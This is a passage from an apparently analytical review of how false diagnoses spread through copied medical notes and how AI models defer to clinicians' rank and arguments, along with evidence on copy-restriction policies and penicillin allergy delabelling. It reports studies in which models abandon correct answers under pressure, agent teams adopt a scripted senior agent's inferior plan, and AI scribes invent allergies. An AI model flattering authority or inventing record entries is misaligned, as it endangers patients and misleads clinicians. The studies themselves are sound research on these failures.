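Repetition matters a great deal in copied notes, but the evidence on how it affects models is mixed. Zeng and Zhang found that redundant information left the main model's estimate unchanged 97% of the time, as it would for a careful reader. Feng and colleagues gave models either repeated evidence or irrelevant text. Neither contained anything new, yet the models' next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. This does not show that repetition made a diagnosis more convincing. Neither experiment put the same false diagnosis into several notes under different names and dates, as copying does in a hospital.

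Models might do better if asked to look for errors. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent searches eight tables of hospital data for planted mistakes, such as demographic details that contradict other evidence about the patient. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), models compared notes with the structured data in the same record, and their most common failure was reaching a verdict before gathering enough evidence. A model that is good at finding errors may still accept the same mistakes when asked to write a summary.

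Newer models have been tested more on real records, but not for this problem. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the records of 405 cancer patients. The models scored between 73.5 and 95.5 out of 100 on avoiding claims that the record did not support. The researchers planted no false entries, so a model that repeated an old mistake from the record would have lost no marks.

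### When one model reads another's notes

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing how a false entry passes through a whole record. They took 300 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, an American database that predates AI documentation, and had models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. They altered each record in one of two ways before a model read it.

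The researchers first lengthened the records by inserting AI-written summaries of the earlier notes, or the same amount of copied human text or standard wording. The AI summaries made the final summary slightly worse in all seven models that read the records, while copied text hardly changed it. When AI summaries made up half the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. The researchers describe the overall effect as about half the ordinary variation between two attempts at the same summary.

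The damage came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording, because copied notes that a model had rephrased did no more damage than the originals. With the AI summaries in the record, final summaries became longer and included more claims that were absent from the clinician's own summary, but hardly any more that contradicted it. Some of the extra claims may have been true but unimportant. This part of the study therefore shows that AI notes can clutter later ones, but provides little evidence about false statements.

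The second alteration is more relevant. The researchers chose a diagnosis that was absent from the patient's record and had a model add it to one passage as an unconfirmed possibility. They then compared a summary of the altered record with a summary of the original. The added mention caused the diagnosis to appear in 24.6% of the main model's summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness, meaning the two often occur together, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated, meaning they rarely do. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

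The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. That is better than the handovers in which "possible" drops out, but the models had been instructed to keep any uncertainty in the notes. A hospital's software may not include that instruction, and the study doesn't show what the models would have done without it.

It is also debatable whether a model has made an error when it repeats a possibility documented in the notes it was asked to summarise. The two models with the best accuracy ratings on the original records passed on the most added diagnoses, and the model with the worst rating passed on the fewest. Models that read more carefully may therefore be more likely to pass on a false entry.

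A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries considered only 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported by the record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. (Seven in 14 is not a typical rate, because the researchers had chosen the pairs so that half of them showed a diagnosis being passed on.)

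A hospital that relied on the usual quality scores would not have noticed the added diagnosis. The researchers made 70 comparisons between summaries with and without it, scoring them by overlap with the clinician's text and by another model's ratings. Only two comparisons showed a difference, and both differences were tiny. A made-up possible diagnosis takes up a few words in a long and otherwise accurate summary, so it barely changes a score for the whole document.

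The researchers ran only open models, on their own computers, to comply with the rules for using the patient data. None of these studies tested a leading commercial model on a whole record with a false entry planted in it. A stronger model might detect that nothing else in the record supports the false diagnosis, or it might pass on more false statements, as the pattern among the open models suggests.

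Liu and colleagues planted their false diagnoses, but AI tools already in use create false entries by themselves. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write the note from a recording of the consultation. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so the entry could lead a doctor to withhold it. Another scribe replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

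*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares what patients say with their records. Its instructions tell the model to treat a two-year-old medication list as less reliable, but allergies as authoritative however old they are. This is sensible for real allergies, which often last for life, but it would also preserve the invented aspirin allergy until the patient happened to say something that contradicted it.

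## Do AI models give way to a clinician's opinion or rank?

Unlike an entry in a record, a clinician can argue with a model. She can state her diagnosis, give her reasons, repeat herself and mention that she runs the department. Researchers have tested all of these on language models. The models often give way, usually more to reasons than to rank, but how often they do varies greatly with the model and the wording.

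### Working from a colleague's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cut each record off before the discussion of the diagnosis and asked AI models for a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps. They tested eight models, most at several settings for how much the model reasons before answering, which made 21 configurations. In each configuration, the model answered every case 20 times under each condition.

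The researchers first gave the models the case alone, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, in one of two versions. The expert version came from the published discussion and included the right diagnosis. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

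The expert list raised the share of model answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the share rose in every setting. The misleading list lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The share did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting, but it fell 29.8 points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The gain is hard to interpret because the right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model that copied the list would have scored as well as one that recognised the answer. The models evidently copied a good deal, since the share of answers with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The right diagnosis also ranked first more often in all 21 settings. This suggests some reasoning, because a model that copies a list still has to choose which item to put first. But Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate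 copying from reasoning.

The loss is easier to interpret. The clinician left out the right diagnosis but didn't argue against it. Some models that would have named it on their own then left it out too, much as the Dutch interns listed fewer possibilities when a family doctor had suggested one. Part of the reason may be that there was room for only seven diagnoses, so each one a model took from the clinician could displace one of its own.

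Clinicians also rated the potential harm of the misleading next steps on the World Health Organization's scale. They judged 246 of the steps potentially harmful.

| Worst likely harm | Number of steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

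These are averages over the 21 settings. A doctor normally asks once, not 20 times, so the chance that a given answer repeats a potentially fatal step is well below the 32% in the third column. GPT-4o did much worse than average, repeating 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once and 29.6% of them in most of its answers.

The table also includes harmful steps that a model would have proposed without seeing the clinician's list. At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but seeing the list raised its overall overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point. It would probably have proposed most of those steps anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, so the list was clearly the cause in that model.

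A doctor who reads the answer can't tell which items the model has taken from her. If she suggests a test to the model and then finds it on the model's list, she may think she has a second opinion, though the agreement may add no more evidence than a copied note would. In an earlier study, GPT-4o's answers also moved towards lists written by practising clinicians. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 8.3% of answers before it saw the clinician's list and in 79.4% afterwards.

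### When the clinician argues

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues made each model commit to one diagnosis and then challenged it. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

GPT-4o accepted 100% of the correct arguments and 97.0% of the misleading ones, so its agreement was almost no guide to whether an argument was correct. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86.4% of the correct arguments and 45.7% of the misleading ones. With reasoning, it accepted only about 6% of the misleading arguments, but also only about 26% of the correct ones.

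Which version of GPT-5 is safer depends on how often the doctor is right. Suppose each version is initially right in 60 of 100 cases, and the doctor challenges every answer she disagrees with. If she is right 80% of the time, she wrongly challenges 12 of the 60 correct answers and rightly challenges 32 of the 40 mistakes. The version without reasoning changes five or six correct answers to wrong ones and corrects about 28 mistakes, so it ends with about 82 cases right. The version with reasoning loses one correct answer and corrects eight mistakes, so it ends with about 68. If the doctor is right only 30% of the time, the version with reasoning does better, ending with about 61 cases right compared with 51 for the version without it. The two versions do equally well when she is right about half the time.

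Models also differ in whether an explanation makes a mistaken clinician more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician explained it and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 42.9% of explained wrong diagnoses and 73.9% of unexplained ones. When Linzmayer and Elhadad added false statements to exam questions, they also found that unexplained statements were more persuasive. A hospital therefore can't assume that either kind of opinion is safer without testing the model it uses.

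### Students, specialists and committees

These clinicians had no stated rank. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied rank. They gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases and added one sentence reporting which answer a medical student, resident, attending physician or specialist had chosen. The table shows how often the models chose the same answer when it was wrong.

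| Who chose the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Specialist | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

Some of these matches would have occurred without the opinion. With no opinion added, GPT-4o got 28.6% of the questions wrong, and each question had four wrong options, so it would pick any particular wrong option about 7% of the time. The figure is about 6% for Qwen and 5% for Claude. A student's mistake therefore had almost no effect, while a specialist's mistake made GPT-4o more than twice as likely to give the same wrong answer and Claude about three times as likely.

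Discounting junior people can also reduce accuracy. In this experiment, the models behaved more like a senior doctor who doesn't listen to a nurse than like a timid nurse. When the medical student had chosen the right answer, GPT-4o was 3.2 points less accurate than with no opinion, and Claude was 4.2 points less accurate. A specialist with the same right answer raised the models' accuracy by 10.1 and 8.8 points, respectively.

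Reasons mattered much more than rank. In a separate test, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 1.2% of the time when a physician contradicted it without giving a title or reasons, 3.8% when the physician gave only a title, 31.2% when the physician gave only reasons, and 38.7% when the physician gave both. GPT-4o had written those reasons itself after being told to justify the wrong option. Valid reasons changed 93.5% of its wrong answers, so it had some ability to tell good reasons from bad. However, its wrong answers were probably on the questions where its confidence was lowest, so the gap between 93.5% and 31.2% may overstate that ability.

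The number of people who disagreed with a model also mattered. When a model had answered a question correctly, the researchers told it that one physician, three unanimous physicians or the hospital's review committee disagreed, without saying what the answer should be.

| Share of correct answers that changed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician disagrees | 0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
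| Three physicians disagree | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee disagrees | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Any of these, but a guideline supports the model | 0% | 0.4–0.9% | 0% |

GPT-4o changed 1.4% of its answers when one physician named a specific wrong answer, 22.0% when three physicians did and 24.1% when the committee did.

It may have been reasonable for a model to change its answer when three physicians disagreed with it. If the physicians had formed their views separately, a model that gets a fifth or a quarter of such questions wrong should have taken them seriously. But the researchers didn't tell the models whether the physicians had worked separately, and the models could not ask. The experiment included only questions that the model had answered correctly, so it counted every change as a failure.

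In another test, the models arguably deferred too little. The researchers told them that the physician had been right and the model wrong in all of the last nine cases. A model with that record should nearly always defer, but GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in only 18.8% of disagreements and Claude in 16.6%.

In the last row of the table, one sentence saying that the current guideline supported the model's original answer almost eliminated the effect of the physicians and the committee. The models never saw the guideline and couldn't check it, so they were following one unverified authority over another. The sentence may not be a reliable safeguard, because it might protect a wrong answer equally well, and models in MedMisBench often accepted invented guidelines.

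The highest rate of giving way to rank comes from *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which pressed nine models for three turns after a correct answer. By the third turn, GPT-4o had abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers when the user merely expressed doubt, and 96.2% when the user played a "Chief of Medicine" and pressed harder each time. Plausible but false physiological arguments overturned 63.1% of them, and warnings that another answer would be safer for the patient overturned 58.1%.

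Yet when Zhu, Pan and colleagues had a senior physician contradict GPT-4o for ten turns instead of three, only 8.3% of its correct answers ever changed. Disagreement without a title changed 22.7%. Their physician repeated the same sentence each time, while the chief's challenges in the other test escalated in response to the model's answers. That probably explains much of the difference, though the questions also differed. Because the same model gave way to a senior doctor in 8% of cases in one test and 96% in the other, neither number can serve as a general rate of deference.

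### Rank among AI agents

Developers have begun to build teams of AI agents that each play a member of a clinical team. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a team of five agents working in sequence. The first added risk scores to the case, and the second proposed the treatment that the guidelines recommended. The third agent played a senior clinician, and the researchers had instructed it to distrust "paper data" and propose an inferior plan. The fourth checked for allergies, absolute contraindications and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

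The senior clinician agent made the same bad recommendation in both configurations, but the final plan followed it in 0 of 10 runs in one and 10 of 10 in the other. The configurations differed only in the instructions to the last two agents. In the second, those instructions described the senior clinician as highly experienced. They also warned that authorities may be wrong, but the warning had no visible effect.

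A difference of 0 to 10 can't be luck, but it comes from one scripted team. It shows how reliably this description changed that team's decision, not how often real systems would fail. The fourth agent, the "process auditor", was also a weaker safeguard than its title suggests, because the researchers had told it to check procedure and not to add its own clinical reasoning. A pharmacist with the same instructions might also have let the plan through.

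Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an AI auditor to estimate how often medical agent teams rely on rank without such a script. The auditor read the discussions of six kinds of team on 14,400 cases and judged that in 28.8% of them the final answer gave weight to an agent's role in place of the evidence. Medical experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 failures of all kinds that the auditor had flagged, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The rate rose from 35.3% the first time a team combined its members' views to 68.8% the third time. That could mean that deference builds up, but teams that need a third attempt may simply have harder cases.

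The auditor found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases. That is a share of all cases, most of which have no correct minority view to suppress. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) looked at teams of three in which one agent had the right answer and the other two shared a wrong one. After reading the others' reasoning, the lone agent switched to the wrong answer in 59–72% of these cases.

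An agent that knows only that two equally good colleagues disagree with it has some reason to switch, since two are more often right than one. But switching harms whoever reads the result, because the final vote looks the same as if all three agents had agreed from the start. The same problem arose when the two physicians each doubted that a patient was fit for surgery and said nothing.

A team's decision can depend more on its leader than on its members' arguments. In *Consistent but Biased* (2026), Bai, Zhang and Wang simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents and 20 published cases of a compressed spinal cord in the neck. They generated the reports on each case once, reused them word for word, and changed only the instructions to the chair, who made the decision, and to the chair's deputy. A chair with no set personality chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs, an autocratic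 one in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%.

Some of this was obedience to instructions, which told the autocratic chair to decide quickly and the avoidant one to dwell on risks. When the instructions described only the chair's character, the figures were 77.5% and 15%. The personalities mostly affected when the chairs chose to operate, since nearly all of them intended surgery eventually. The researchers did not judge which decisions were right.

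In one case, a 75-year-old man's walking had worsened for two years, and his scans suggested both excess fluid in the brain and pressure on the spinal cord. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation in all three runs and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real surgeons had also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse for a year, and he then received a shunt to drain the fluid.

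### Deference without fear

Unlike a nurse, a model has no job to protect, so its deference needs another explanation. Lopez and colleagues suspect the later stages of training, in which developers adapt a model to please ordinary users, who tend to like agreement. The deference could also come from the text used in initial training. Specialists are right about medicine more often than students, and a model trained on enough text will have learned this.

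*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The researchers staged conversations in which one character tried to change another's mind, with pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. In all six models, the higher-ranking character succeeded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. They then compared versions of two other models with and without preference tuning, the stage in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. The gap hardly differed, at 3.8 points with tuning and 3.4 without in one model, and 2.9 and 2.7 in the other. However, the versions without preference tuning had already learned from examples of helpful answers, so the agreeable habit could have come from those examples.

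*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI models respond to credibility rather than the power to command. In the study, an agent representing the general public discussed with another agent which of two texts was better. Agents with the title of specialist, expert or attorney drew the public's agent towards their view more than judges, foremen and managers did. In GPT-4o, on one of two sets of texts, agreement rose by 7.2 points with the experts and 2.8 points with the judges, foremen and managers. The agents with titles mostly kept their positions while the public's agent moved. However, the differences are small, and the question of which text is better has no correct answer.

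Zhu, Pan and colleagues ran a check that bears on whether GPT-4o gives way to physicians because of a tendency to please the user. They showed it an AI's answer and a physician's answer and asked it to judge between them as a neutral party. If that tendency were the cause, GPT-4o should have sided with a mistaken physician less often than when the physician challenged it directly. It sided with the mistaken physician in 1.7% of cases, compared with 1.2% under direct challenge. The check is weak because both rates are so low, and it didn't include the insistent pressure under which GPT-4o gives way most.

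So the effect of a specialist's title, and the team's adoption of the senior agent's plan, resemble the second of the three reasons people stay silent, deference in the strict sense. Some of Hofling's nurses noticed the overdose but trusted the doctor, and the last two agents in the team had the guideline's plan in front of them but went with the experienced clinician. The likeness is fairly deep, because both the nurses and the agents judged a statement by its source.

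The diagnoses that disappeared when a clinician left them off her list look more like a failure to notice, because the model omitted them entirely instead of mentioning them and then deferring to the clinician. But a nurse who overlooks a dose on a label never had the dose in mind, while these models had often produced the diagnosis when they were given the case without the list. A more conspicuous label could help the nurse, but it wouldn't help a model that the clinician's list has steered away from an answer it could otherwise find.

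When challenged by the "Chief of Medicine", GPT-4o gave replies that were submissive as well as wrong. They scored 0.65 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 under plain doubt. The resemblance to fear is probably only outward, because a model can reproduce the way junior doctors address an angry chief in novels, films and case reports without having anything to be afraid of.

The deputy in the simulated spine department is further evidence that fear doesn't explain why AI models defer. It raised 3.4 objections per run with a neutral chair and 1.0 with an autocratic one, but its instructions for the autocratic chair had told it to blunt its disagreement. When Bai and colleagues instead told it only what the chair was like, including that the chair could take disagreement as a personal challenge, it still raised 3.0. A human deputy would have held back without being told to.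 The test is limited, though, because the deputy always spoke before the chair and so never faced an angry reply.

### Do newer models and longer reasoning help?

They often do, though how much varies by model and reasoning setting. The misleading list lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. It lowered Qwen3's score by 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Under the four kinds of pressure that Xiao and colleagues applied, GPT-4o kept about 42% of its correct answers on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason at length, each kept more than 85%. In the staged conversations, the advantage of rank was 6.1 points in a small Llama model and 1.6 in a large one. Many of the worst results in this research come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

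The trend has exceptions. More reasoning did not consistently change Claude Sonnet 4.5's losses from the misleading list. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters resisted pressure better than one with 30 billion. When Choi and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 in the role of the general public, it agreed with the expert on every text in one of their two sets by the fourth turn. GPT-4o agreed less, mainly because its expert often declined to take a side. When the researchers excluded those cases, the two models gave way to a similar degree.

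The newest model is not always the least likely to give way. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 39.8% of its correct answers when three physicians disagreed without giving a reason, four times as many as GPT-4o did. It had less reason to defer, since it had answered more of the exam questions correctly than GPT-4o (80.8% against 71.4%).

A model can also resist persuasion without judging arguments any better. The reasoning version of Qwen3 rejected 93% of misleading arguments, but also 88% of correct ones. Vijjini and colleagues got a similar result when they instructed GPT-5 not to let rank influence it. The success rate of high-ranking speakers fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and that of low-ranking speakers from 15.7% to 1.6%. The advantage of higher rank therefore shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, but only because almost nobody could persuade the model any more.

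## Does it help to mark where entries came from and to remove wrong ones?

Clinicians and AI models would have less reason to judge an entry by its author's rank if the record showed what the author had observed. Hospitals have tried to show this by marking copied text, and they have also tried restricting copying and removing entries that turn out to be false. The evidence is best for removal, because doctors can test some entries, such as penicillin allergies.

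### What the safety bodies recommend

In February 2015 the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety, a group of hospitals, software companies and safety experts, began work on copying. A year later it released four recommendations. ECRI Institute's *Safe Practice Recommendations for Copy and Paste* (2017) says that software should make copied text easy to identify and its source readily available, and that hospitals should train staff to copy safely and monitor how they do it. At the time, only 24% of organisations had any policy on copying, according to a federal report that Tsou and colleagues cite.

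The US standards institute, NIST, studied how clinicians copied text in a record system used by an Army research centre. In *Examining the Copy and Paste Function*, Lowry, Ramaiah and colleagues concluded that readers need to know who copied a passage, what that person changed, and when. They also found that clinicians often forget to edit what they have pasted, largely because of interruptions. According to ECRI Institute, NIST also said that clinicians should never copy dates, blood bank information or a patient's demographic details, and should avoid copying new medication orders.

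NIST wanted software to show the full history of a passage only when a user asks for it. Its reason, quoted in Miliard's *NIST weighs in on EHR copy-and-paste safety*, was that a constant display could overwhelm clinicians and lead them to take wrong actions. This is sensible for busy readers, but the history then helps only those who already have doubts. The physician who read "PE" in the 78-year-old's record had no doubts until the patient spoke up, so he would have had no reason to ask for the history.

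Marking also has practical drawbacks. Several organisations told the Partnership that their record systems slowed down noticeably after they introduced marking, and Tsou and colleagues warn that users may turn such a feature off. The Partnership chose its recommendations by ranking possible solutions for feasibility, importance and impact, but it had no trials showing that any of them made patients safer.

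### Does marking change what readers notice?

Farri, Rahman and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of a Prototype Visualization Tool for New Information*, tested software that highlighted new information in a note rather than marking copied text, with different colours for symptoms, laboratory results, plans and so on. Eight interns each worked through two patients' records, one with the highlighting and one without, and said aloud what they were thinking. With the highlighting, they mentioned an average of 2.3 pieces of information they could not find, compared with 6.8 without it.

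With only eight interns, that difference could be due to chance. The paper also leaves unclear whether the tool saved time, because its abstract and results section give the two average times (36 and 43 minutes) in opposite orders. The experiment measured how well interns found new facts, not how well they noticed that an old one was false. Highlighting the new text might even draw attention away from the copied text, where an old mistake would be.

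The US government spent $1.9 million on a larger project based on the same idea. According to AHRQ's *Discovery and Visualization of New Information from Clinical Reports*, the team built a working tool by 2018 and tested how easily clinicians could use it in a trial version of a record system. Neither project measured whether patients did better, so the case for marking where entries came from relies on reasoning about why it should help.

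The ability to trace text also does not seem to discourage copying. In Grattan and colleagues' study of an Oregon intensive care unit, residents copied more over the years even though the software labelled what they copied. But tracing can only influence authors if somebody uses the results, and Grattan and colleagues recommend giving clinicians individual feedback on how much they copy. Such feedback might be efficient, because in one study of copied examinations that Tsou and colleagues review, 4.2% of authors did more than 80% of the copying.

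A hospital could also use the similarity between notes to decide which ones to audit. *Copying in medical documentation* (Tsimiklis, Howson and colleagues, 2025) compared consecutive ward-round notes at an Australian hospital and found mistaken copying in 8.3% of them. A run of more than 850 unchanged characters predicted a mistake reasonably well. But the study found only eight mistakes, so another hospital should check the threshold before relying on it.

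### What happened when hospitals restricted copying

The Tri-Service General Hospital in Taiwan went further in July 2016, when its computers began blocking staff from saving any progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier ones. In *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues compared the six months before the rule with the two and a half years after it, using 167,736 discharge records and a monthly check of a tenth of the inpatient notes.

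| Period | Prevalence of copying | Readmitted for the same disease within 14 days | Discharge summaries finished within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2016 (before the rule) | 35.7% | 3.46% | 93.7% |
| July 2016–May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.68% | 90.6% |
| June–September 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% | 91.8% |
| September 2017–December 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% | 92.6% |

Over the whole period after the rule, readmissions averaged 1.5%, less than half the earlier rate. Deaths and length of stay did not change. Doctors finished discharge summaries later at first, but most of that delay disappeared.

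The timing makes it doubtful that the rule caused the fall in readmissions. Copying fell most in the first year, by nine percentage points, but readmissions fell by less than one point that year. The large fall in readmissions came in the summer of 2017, when copying was rising again by almost three points a month. Something else may have changed at about that time. For example, the hospital moved its inpatient medication notes into the electronic record in 2017. Without a comparison hospital, the study cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of such changes.

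This study does not show that banning copying reduces readmissions, although Grattan and colleagues cite it as evidence that it does. The hospital did not ban copying, and comparing readmissions before and after cannot show what caused a change. Their claim that bans have not proved a lasting solution is better supported, since copying in Taiwan rose again after about a year.

A similarity rule also does not test whether the text is true. A note with one false diagnosis and plenty of new wording would pass, while an accurate note on a patient whose condition had not changed might fail. The doctor could then reword the note until it passed, which would make old information look new.

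Other hospitals have redesigned the note instead. In *A Prescription for Note Bloat* (2018), four American teaching hospitals gave interns a lecture and an optional template that filled in little text automatically and prompted them to enter the day's relevant laboratory results themselves. Reviewers rated the later notes as better, including on accuracy. The notes were also about 25% shorter, and interns signed them 1.3 hours earlier in the day. But the first set of notes came from September to December and the second from April to June. American interns start in the summer, so those who wrote the later notes had about six months' more experience, which could explain some of the improvement. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

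A template at a Johns Hopkins hospital copied forward only the assessment and plan, the part of the note where a doctor interprets the findings and decides what to do. It left the patient's account and the examination blank each day. Sridharan and Dungarani report in *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes* that average copied content fell from 34% to 21% within 30 days.

That design would have helped the paralysed motorcyclist, because the surgeons could not have reused an old examination without noticing. It would have done less for the patient who never received heparin, because those doctors copied a plan. The Johns Hopkins template still allowed copying in the part of the note where reviewers have found most of the mistakes. In the Oregon notes, 86% of the errors in copied text were in the assessment and plan, and all eight mistakes that Tsimiklis and colleagues found were in the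 list of the patient's current problems. Some of this pattern may arise because mistakes elsewhere are harder to check, since nothing else in a record confirms what a patient said that morning. Even so, a hospital shouldn't use a drop in the percentage of copied text to measure how many errors it has prevented.

Switching off the function that copies a whole note does not eliminate clutter either. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes a project to improve inpatient notes at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system that had already disabled that function for inpatients.

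### Penicillin allergy, an entry that doctors can test

Restrictions on copying may slow the spread of false entries, but they leave existing ones in place. The best-studied example of a false entry is penicillin allergy. About 10% of patients in the UK have the allergy in their records, and about 90% of those entries are inaccurate, according to *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score*. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2023) say in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* that under 5% of patients recorded as allergic truly are.

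Most of these penicillin allergy labels date from childhood. A child with a viral infection takes penicillin and develops a rash, which the virus may have caused, and someone records an allergy. Other labels come from nausea or diarrhoea, which are side effects, not allergies. The observation was often accurate but the conclusion was wrong, and usually only the conclusion reaches the allergy list.

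For decades afterwards, doctors who see the label choose other antibiotics. *Prolonged versus single dose in penicillin oral challenge testing* summarises research in which patients with the label stayed in hospital longer and were more likely to receive an inappropriate antibiotic and to acquire bacteria that resist several drugs. The label may not cause all of this, because sicker people take more antibiotics and so have more chances to acquire a label. But its effect on the choice of drug is hard to dispute, because an allergy entry is meant to change what doctors prescribe.

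To remove a penicillin allergy label, doctors usually give a skin test and, if it is negative, a dose of penicillin under observation. Skin tests require specialists, and many places have too few. In the PALACE trial, Copaescu and colleagues tested whether doctors in the United States, Canada and Australia could skip the skin test. They enrolled adults who scored below 3 on PEN-FAST, a short checklist that estimates the risk of a true allergy from the patient's history. They randomly assigned each patient to go straight to the observed dose or to have the skin test first.

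Going straight to the dose was no worse than the standard procedure, within the margin the researchers had set in advance, and no patient had a serious adverse event. This is much stronger evidence than any hospital has for marking copied text. It applies to low-risk patients, though newer work is extending it. *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* describes a pharmacist-led programme that gave the dose to patients with more alarming histories, and concludes that this was reasonably safe once ten years had passed since the reaction.

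The observed dose works because it adds new evidence. Rereading the record more carefully could have shown that the evidence for an allergy was weak, but not that the patient could take penicillin.

### Do removed labels come back?

For *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* (2024), Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues telephoned the trial's patients six months later. Of the 377 whose labels had been removed, 351 answered. Every patient was supposed to receive a letter confirming the result, but 23 of those who answered (6.6%) still considered themselves allergic and 34 (9.7%) were avoiding penicillin.

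Most of the 23 had a reason, so a label that returns after removal is not always a mistake. Eleven had reported an adverse event in the first five days after the test, seven had one later, and only five had reported no problem. Of all the patients who answered, 11 (3.1%, which the paper misprints as 0.3%) reported later reactions that seemed to involve the immune system after taking penicillin again. None of the reactions was severe.

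The study measured how often patients still believed they were allergic, not how often the allergy stayed in their medical records, which the researchers did not check. Staff usually fill in the allergy list by asking the patient, so if 1,000 people lose the label and 6.6% still call themselves allergic, about 66 could have it restored the next time a nurse asks. The label may also remain in old notes, at a pharmacy or in another hospital's record, and a doctor could copy it back from any of these.

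Deleting the entry does not prevent this, because an empty allergy list looks the same whether the patient passed a test or nobody asked. Replacing the entry with the evidence would be safer, for example "took amoxicillin under observation on 3 March 2026, no reaction". A nurse who hears "I'm allergic to penicillin" can then weigh that statement against the recorded result and ask whether anything has happened since. The correction in the 78-year-old's record was less useful because it gave the conclusion but no test or scan to support it.

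Medication lists need this kind of correction more often than allergy lists do, because prescriptions change frequently. Hospitals correct them through medication reconciliation, in which a nurse, pharmacist or doctor compares the recorded list with what the patient actually takes and resolves each difference. They normally do this when a patient arrives, moves between wards or goes home. Unlike marking, reconciliation does not depend on someone first suspecting an entry. But the patient may misremember, and the other sources may all come from one outdated prescription.

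### What a label would have to show an AI model

Record systems can already trace the origin of some text. Epic's, for example, labels text as typed, copied or templated. For data that move between systems, the widely used FHIR standard has a provenance format that can record which person or software produced an item, when, and from which earlier items. But each hospital's software still has to fill in this information and show it to the reader.

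Tracing can also mislead readers. Grattan and colleagues warn that Epic's system may credit an intermediate author instead of the first one. If a specialist pastes a student's guess into a note and a resident copies that note, the software may attribute the guess to the specialist. A reader would then trust the guess more than if it had no label.

In the exam-question experiments, language models largely ignored claims attributed to patients but often followed claims attributed to an authority or given without a source. A label that gives only the author's role could therefore make a model more likely to accept a copied error, or to dismiss a correction marked "patient-reported", such as the 78-year-old's.

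A better label would show the original observation, its date, and whether later entries are copies of it. The cases described so far give some idea of how well this would work.

| False or misleading entry | What the label would show | What would settle the matter |
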